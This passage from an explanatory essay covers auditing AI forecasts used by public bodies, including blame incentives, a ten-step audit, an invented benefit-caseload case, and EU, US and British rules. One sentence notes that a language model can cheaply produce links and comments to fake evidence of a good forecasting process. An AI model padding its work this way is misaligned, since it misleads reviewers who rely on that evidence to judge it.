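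These results favour judging public forecasters on both, but the setting made it unusually easy to learn from outcomes. Participants in the outcome group received about three new scores a month, while the Bank of England, which forecasts quarterly, can score only four new year-ahead inflation forecasts a year. Participants' jobs also didn't depend on their scores. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a thesis that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve judgements on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse. Forecasting inflation or budget deficits can be both highly random and politically charged.

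AI also makes some evidence of a good process easier to fake. Part of the tournament's process score counted links and comments, and a language model can produce dozens of either in seconds. Reviewers of an AI forecast would do better to check whether its sources and reasons affected the predicted number.

### Can a review protect people without excusing them?

A well-known aviation program encourages people to admit mistakes. It lets American pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the regulator will generally not impose a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

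A forecasting body could adopt a similar rule. An analyst who found that the AI system had received last month's data would have ten days to report it without risking punishment. The body would still publish the mistake and its effect on the forecast, but not the analyst's name. Anonymity would be hard to preserve if only four people ran the system, so the promise not to punish would matter more.

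A promise of protection could let negligent people escape punishment they deserve. It should therefore exclude repeated carelessness, deliberate violations such as skipping a required check to save time, and concealment such as altering the record afterwards. Chang and colleagues also warn that judging people only on process may make them feel so safe that they don't look for something better.

One way to separate negligence from bad luck is to ask whether the reviewer would punish the same conduct if the forecast had been right. An analyst who skipped the data check was equally careless whether or not the data turned out to be correct. If the reviewer would have ignored the skipped check after a correct forecast, the punishment is partly for the outcome.

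To apply that test, a public body has to review successes too, but Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. Adding ten randomly chosen forecasts to a yearly review of the ten largest misses would roughly double the work. But it could reveal forecasts that were accurate only because two errors cancelled out, and it would avoid the forecaster's dilemma, in which reviewing only disasters rewards exaggerated warnings.

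Fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder for anyone to choose a convenient standard once the result is known. The body can name the data vintage, the benchmark and the size of miss that will trigger an investigation. But nobody can anticipate everything, and staff may concentrate on whatever the criteria measure. Reviewers should be free to add other tests, provided they say which ones they chose after seeing the outcome.

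### "The model said so"

An AI system has no career to protect, so it has no personal reason to hide a mistake or defend last year's forecast. This is an advantage over a committee that has to admit it was wrong. But the developers who chose the system's training data and settings, the managers who chose to buy it, and the officials who decided how far to trust it all have reputations at stake.

AI forecasts also give officials a new excuse. An official who followed the model can blame it for a miss, while one who overruled it and was wrong has nobody else to blame. Suppose the AI forecast has a 40% chance of missing badly and the official's own forecast has a 25% chance. If the official expects half the blame for a miss after following the model and all of it after overruling the model, the expected blame is 0.20 for following and 0.25 for overruling, so the official has an incentive to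 follow the model even though its forecast is more likely to miss badly.

A public body can weaken this incentive by recording both the AI forecast and the official's own estimate before the outcome is known, then scoring both every time. Officials would get credit for overruling the model when that helped. An official who always accepted the model's forecast would have to explain why, even when it was right.

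## How would a full audit run, and how much of it do present rules require?

No established standard exists for auditing an AI forecast after the fact. Central banks, budget offices, weather agencies and auditors already use most of the necessary practices, but separately. The ten steps below combine those practices into one sequence. Nobody appears to have tried the whole sequence on an AI forecast, so a public body that adopts it should expect to make changes.

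### Ten steps

1. Register the forecast and its use. The public body lists every AI forecast that officials rely on, with the person responsible, the decision it informs and the harm a large error could do. British departments already keep similar lists of their "business-critical" models. As the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) explains, one test is whether errors could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage.

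2. Fix the scoring rule, benchmarks and review dates before anyone knows the outcome. The body also names the data vintage that will count as the outturn. The Bank of England's usual three-year wait gives statisticians time to reconcile the GDP data at least twice, but it means that the final score for a year-ahead GDP forecast arrives about four years after the forecast. The body therefore needs a date for a provisional score too.

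3. Review on a schedule and after large misses. If the body defines a large miss as two standard deviations of past errors, a sound forecast will still trigger an extra review about one time in 20. A body with 100 forecasts a year should expect about five such reviews even if nothing is wrong.

4. Secure the record. The auditors take a copy of everything the body saved on the day of the forecast and check its hash. They ask the supplier to keep the model version available. They also collect the briefing notes and emails before anyone has a reason to tidy them up.

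5. Test the whole track record. Auditors should do this before they study the miss itself, because someone who has already settled on an explanation may go looking for it in the older data.

6. Split the particular error. The auditors rerun the forecast with the actual inputs, changing them in the order the body chose in step 2, and check the largest parts with a second model.

7. Examine how officials used the forecast. The auditors compare the forecast with the briefing that decision-makers received and with what they then did. In its case studies, the National Audit Office found that departments often planned around a single best estimate and seldom prepared for other plausible outcomes.

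8. Let the forecaster reply. The staff and the supplier get a fixed period, perhaps four weeks, to correct facts and dispute the reasoning. The auditors publish the replies in full, so that readers can see what the forecaster contested.

9. Publish the verdict, the scores, the split and the replies, with a list of anything withheld and the reason.

10. Follow up. The body reports by a set date what it has changed, and the next scheduled review starts by checking whether the changes improved the forecasts.

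### Five possible verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The unexplained part is within its normal range, the inputs were reasonable and the record shows no lasting fault | None, or a wider stated range |
| Avoidable model fault | Evidence available at the time pointed to the fault, and correcting it would have improved the forecast | Repair or replace the model |
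| Bad input | Somebody gave the system wrong or outdated data, or an assumption that was already unreasonable | Better checks on inputs |
| Misuse of a sound forecast | Officials ignored its range or its conditions | Better briefing |
| Not enough evidence | The record is missing or too short to choose between explanations | Better records, or more outturns |

One audit can reach several verdicts, because different parts of an error have different causes and a forecast can be both faulty and misused by officials. A verdict of "not enough evidence" does not clear the forecaster. If evidence is missing because the body didn't keep it, the auditors should report that as a separate failure, so that the body can't escape blame by losing its records.

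### An invented case

Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to forecast how many people will claim a benefit each quarter, and uses the forecast to decide how many staff it needs. For one quarter, the system forecast 400,000 claims, with a 95% range of 350,000 to 450,000, but 460,000 people claimed. The ministry had said in advance that it would audit any miss of more than 50,000.

The auditors start with the previous 19 quarters, for which the ministry's staff had already split the errors. The unexplained remainders averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 12,000. But the last five were all positive, so the system had been forecasting slightly too few claims. If positive and negative remainders are equally likely and independent, five in a row will have the same sign about 6% of the time, so the run is worth noting but is weak evidence of bias.

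They then split the new error:

| Cause | Claims above forecast |
|---|---|
| Unemployment was higher than in the path the ministry gave the system | 30,000 |
| The government widened eligibility after the forecast | 10,000 |
| Statisticians revised the data | 5,000 |
| Remainder | 15,000 |
| Total | 60,000 |

The unemployment path came from the country's independent budget forecaster. It was the latest available, and outside forecasters expected much the same, so it was not a bad input. The ministry couldn't have known about the policy change or the revisions.

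The remainder is 1.25 standard deviations from zero. On a bell curve, a remainder at least that large, in either direction, occurs about 21% of the time, so this one is ordinary. The 12,000 describes only what was left of earlier errors after similar reruns, so comparing the whole 60,000 with it would wrongly make the miss look extreme, at five standard deviations.

However, this is the sixth positive remainder in a row. If successive forecast errors were independent, the chance of six in a row on the same side would be 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%, but they often aren't. If each remainder had a two-in-three chance of falling on the same side as the one before, the chance would be 13%. The 3% figure also assumes that the auditors decided in advance to test the latest six, because a run of at least six on one side will occur somewhere in 20 independent quarters about 24% of the time.

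A fair verdict is that this quarter's miss was an ordinary error, but there is not enough evidence to say whether the model has developed a fault. The auditors should look again after two more quarters. If both remainders are positive, the run will be eight quarters long, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the remainders were independent. The ministry would then find it hard to call the fault unavoidable, since the audit had warned it.

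Several findings would change the verdict. Suppose unemployment was 100,000 above the path and the system assumes 30 extra claims for every 100 extra unemployed people, or 30,000 in total. If the true figure, based on the ministry's past records, is 45 per 100, the system's underestimate explains the whole remainder, and the verdict becomes an avoidable model fault. The verdict would also be an avoidable model fault if a simple autoregression, given the same unemployment path, had clearly beaten the system over the 20 quarters. If staff had used an old unemployment path when a newer one was available, the part of the 30,000 that the newer path would have removed would come from a bad input.

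The auditors should judge the ministry's use of the forecast by what the briefing said and how managers staffed for it. If managers saw the range and arranged temporary staff for up to 450,000 claims, they used the forecast sensibly. If the briefing gave only the 400,000 figure and the ministry had no spare staff, the auditors should add a finding of misuse, whatever they conclude about the model.

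### Would the EU's AI Act apply?

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether a person is eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The invented ministry's system predicts a total and doesn't evaluate any claimant, so on a plain reading it isn't high-risk. Inflation forecasts aren't on the list either.

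Whether a forecasting system is high-risk depends on what officials do with its predictions. The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, classes a system that prioritises limited home-care hours among eligible people as high-risk. A system that forecasts total demand for home care probably would not be. For emergencies, the Commission excludes systems that identify flood-prone regions or model how a wildfire might spread, but includes a wildfire system that also dispatches firefighters or clearly recommends where to send them. So the same forecast can become high-risk when someone connects it to a dispatch system.

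A forecast about a group can also count. The Commission's examples include a system that predicts a risk group's annual medical cost, which counts because the insurer uses the prediction to set each member's premium. These boundaries may still change, since the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the Commission's guidelines on this part of the list as a draft open for consultation.

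Even for systems on the list, most of the duties have not taken effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems they already use comply.

The duties would help auditors only in part. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, but these need to be kept for only six months. A body that deleted its logs then would have none left when the actual result for a year-ahead forecast became available. Providers, the companies or public bodies that develop the systems, must also monitor them after release. The 2026 amendment dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

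Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the amendment postponed the section that defines high-risk systems, so the duty probably has little effect on listed uses before December 2027. According to the consultancy 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025), serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm can be indirect, so a high-risk system that badly underestimated the need for ambulances might qualify, but an inflation forecast that was three points too low would not, even if it cost the public a lot of money.

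### What do US rules require?

The main US rule is memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It applies to federal agencies, including independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve Board, but not to the Congressional Budget Office, which belongs to Congress. Nearly all of these agencies must publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year. An agency that forecasts its caseload with AI would normally have to list that system, even if no other part of the memo applies to it.

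The stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights, safety or access to government services. The agency must test such a system before using it, monitor it afterwards and set a schedule for reassessing it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop it must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. If the agency can't meet the minimum requirements and has no waiver, it must stop using the system.

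The memo lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including decisions about benefits and, in law enforcement, the "forecast of crime". A federal agency that made Plainfield-style predictions a principal basis for its patrols would therefore face the stricter rules. The EU's list covers predictions about a person's risk of offending, but not predictions about places. The US list doesn't include inflation or caseload forecasts, but it isn't exhaustive. If an agency closed local offices mainly because an AI system predicted low demand, that use might meet the definition of high-impact.

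Agencies may interpret "principal basis" narrowly. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that most common uses of AI in hiring are not high-impact. It reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review supplies the justification for the decision, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards.

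The advice concerns hiring, but the same reasoning would exempt most economic forecasts, since officials nearly always review them before acting. Mustacchi identified this problem at central banks, where an AI system can shape a decision without making it. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency that exempted a forecast just because officials review it would be misreading the memo.

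US record-keeping rules also leave a gap. Under new National Archives guidance, using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Agencies don't have to keep AI material that staff use for "personal convenience" (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). An economist might reasonably decide that a quick chatbot question about next year's inflation falls in that category. If the answer then influenced the official forecast, auditors would need it, so a forecasting body should set a stricter rule of its own.

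A separate White House memo on buying AI directs agencies to obtain documentation from suppliers, including scores on tests of accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. This documentation is useful when choosing a supplier, but a general accuracy score is weak evidence of how well a model will forecast benefit claims.

### What does British guidance require?

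British guidance covers all kinds of models, so it applies to a department's forecast whether or not AI produced it. The government tightened its guidance after 2012, when modelling errors contributed to the collapse of a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. The senior official in each department is responsible for the quality of its models. The Treasury's rules state that "transparency should be the norm", and the main guide to government analysis, the Aqua Book, calls for an independent check.

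In practice, departments often fell short. In 2022 the National Audit Office counted 962 business-critical models and found that departments defined "business-critical" in at least six ways. It found no public information about 45 of the 75 models it sampled. Nine of 17 departments had published their own lists of models since 2013, but only four had updated them since January 2017. The person who checked a model often worked in the same team as the person who built it. In one department's accounts, auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody had independently verified.

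The National Audit Office found that some departments routinely compared their forecasts with what happened, but it presented this as good practice rather than something every department did. These findings are nearly five years old, so some departments may have improved since. The office's framework for reviewing models has eight parts, including the data, the assumptions, the uncertainty and how officials use the results. An auditor could use most of it for steps 6 and 7.

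Since 2024, central government departments have also had to publish records about algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. A caseload forecast that determined how many staff each local office received might qualify, but it is less clear whether an inflation forecast that a committee weighs against other evidence would. The records describe a tool and how people oversee it, but they don't track its errors over time.

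### Which steps does no rule cover?

The table shows the nearest rule for each step and whether it reaches an ordinary forecast of inflation or caseloads.

| Step | Nearest rule | Does it reach such a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Register | US inventory of AI uses; British lists of models | Yes, though British practice was patchy in 2022 |
| Fix the scoring in advance | US reassessment schedule for high-impact AI | Rarely, and it sets no scoring rule |
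| Review on schedule and after misses | EU budget directive; the OBR's yearly duty | Budget forecasts only, and no trigger for a single large miss |
| Secure the record | EU logs; US records rules | EU: no. US: sometimes |
| Test the track record | EU budget directive | Budget forecasts only |
| Split the error | None | No |
| Examine the use | British guidance on models | Partly |
| Let the forecaster reply | None | No |
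| Publish | EU budget directive; the OBR's yearly duty | Budget forecasts only |
| Follow up | EU budget directive | Only after four years of significant bias |

Older budget rules cover more of the audit than the new AI rules do. Lawmakers wrote the AI rules mainly to protect individuals from harmful decisions, whereas a bad inflation forecast harms everyone a little. Forecasts of hospital demand or benefit claims can affect many people, but they usually fall outside the AI rules because they don't judge individuals, and outside the budget rules unless they feed into a fiscal plan.

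### How much should the public see?

If each full audit took 20 working days, auditing all 962 of the British models once a year would occupy about 87 people full time. Spending one day on each would take four or five people. A government could therefore score every forecast automatically, which takes little work once the scoring rule exists, and keep full audits for large misses and a random sample. Skipping checks can also be costly, since the National Audit Office concluded that errors in government models had directly caused significant losses of public money.

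Confidentiality is a better reason to limit the public's access than the auditors'. The ministry's records may contain claimants' personal data, and the supplier may have trade secrets, but the ministry can publish the errors, the split and the verdict without revealing either. Mustacchi likewise asks central banks for traceability rather than full publication.

Public bodies can also limit disclosure through the contracts they sign. Under M-25-21, agencies must release custom AI code where practicable, unless a contract prevents it. An agency can therefore accept a clause that bars release and later truthfully cite it as the reason for not publishing.

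Market sensitivity matters most for central banks, but it declines over time. A year-ahead inflation forecast is at least a year old by the time the actual inflation figure is known, and traders have little use for it by then. The prompt may still be valuable to them if the bank is using it for new forecasts, because a trader with the prompt, the same data and a commercially available model could estimate the next forecast before the bank published it. The bank could show the prompt to the auditors immediately and publish it after replacing it.

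The audit's conclusions can move markets as well. If auditors announced in March that a bank's system had been forecasting inflation half a point too low, traders would expect the bank to raise its May forecast and might start betting on higher interest rates. The bank could avoid this by publishing the audit on the same day as the May forecast, with a note on how far it had corrected for the bias.
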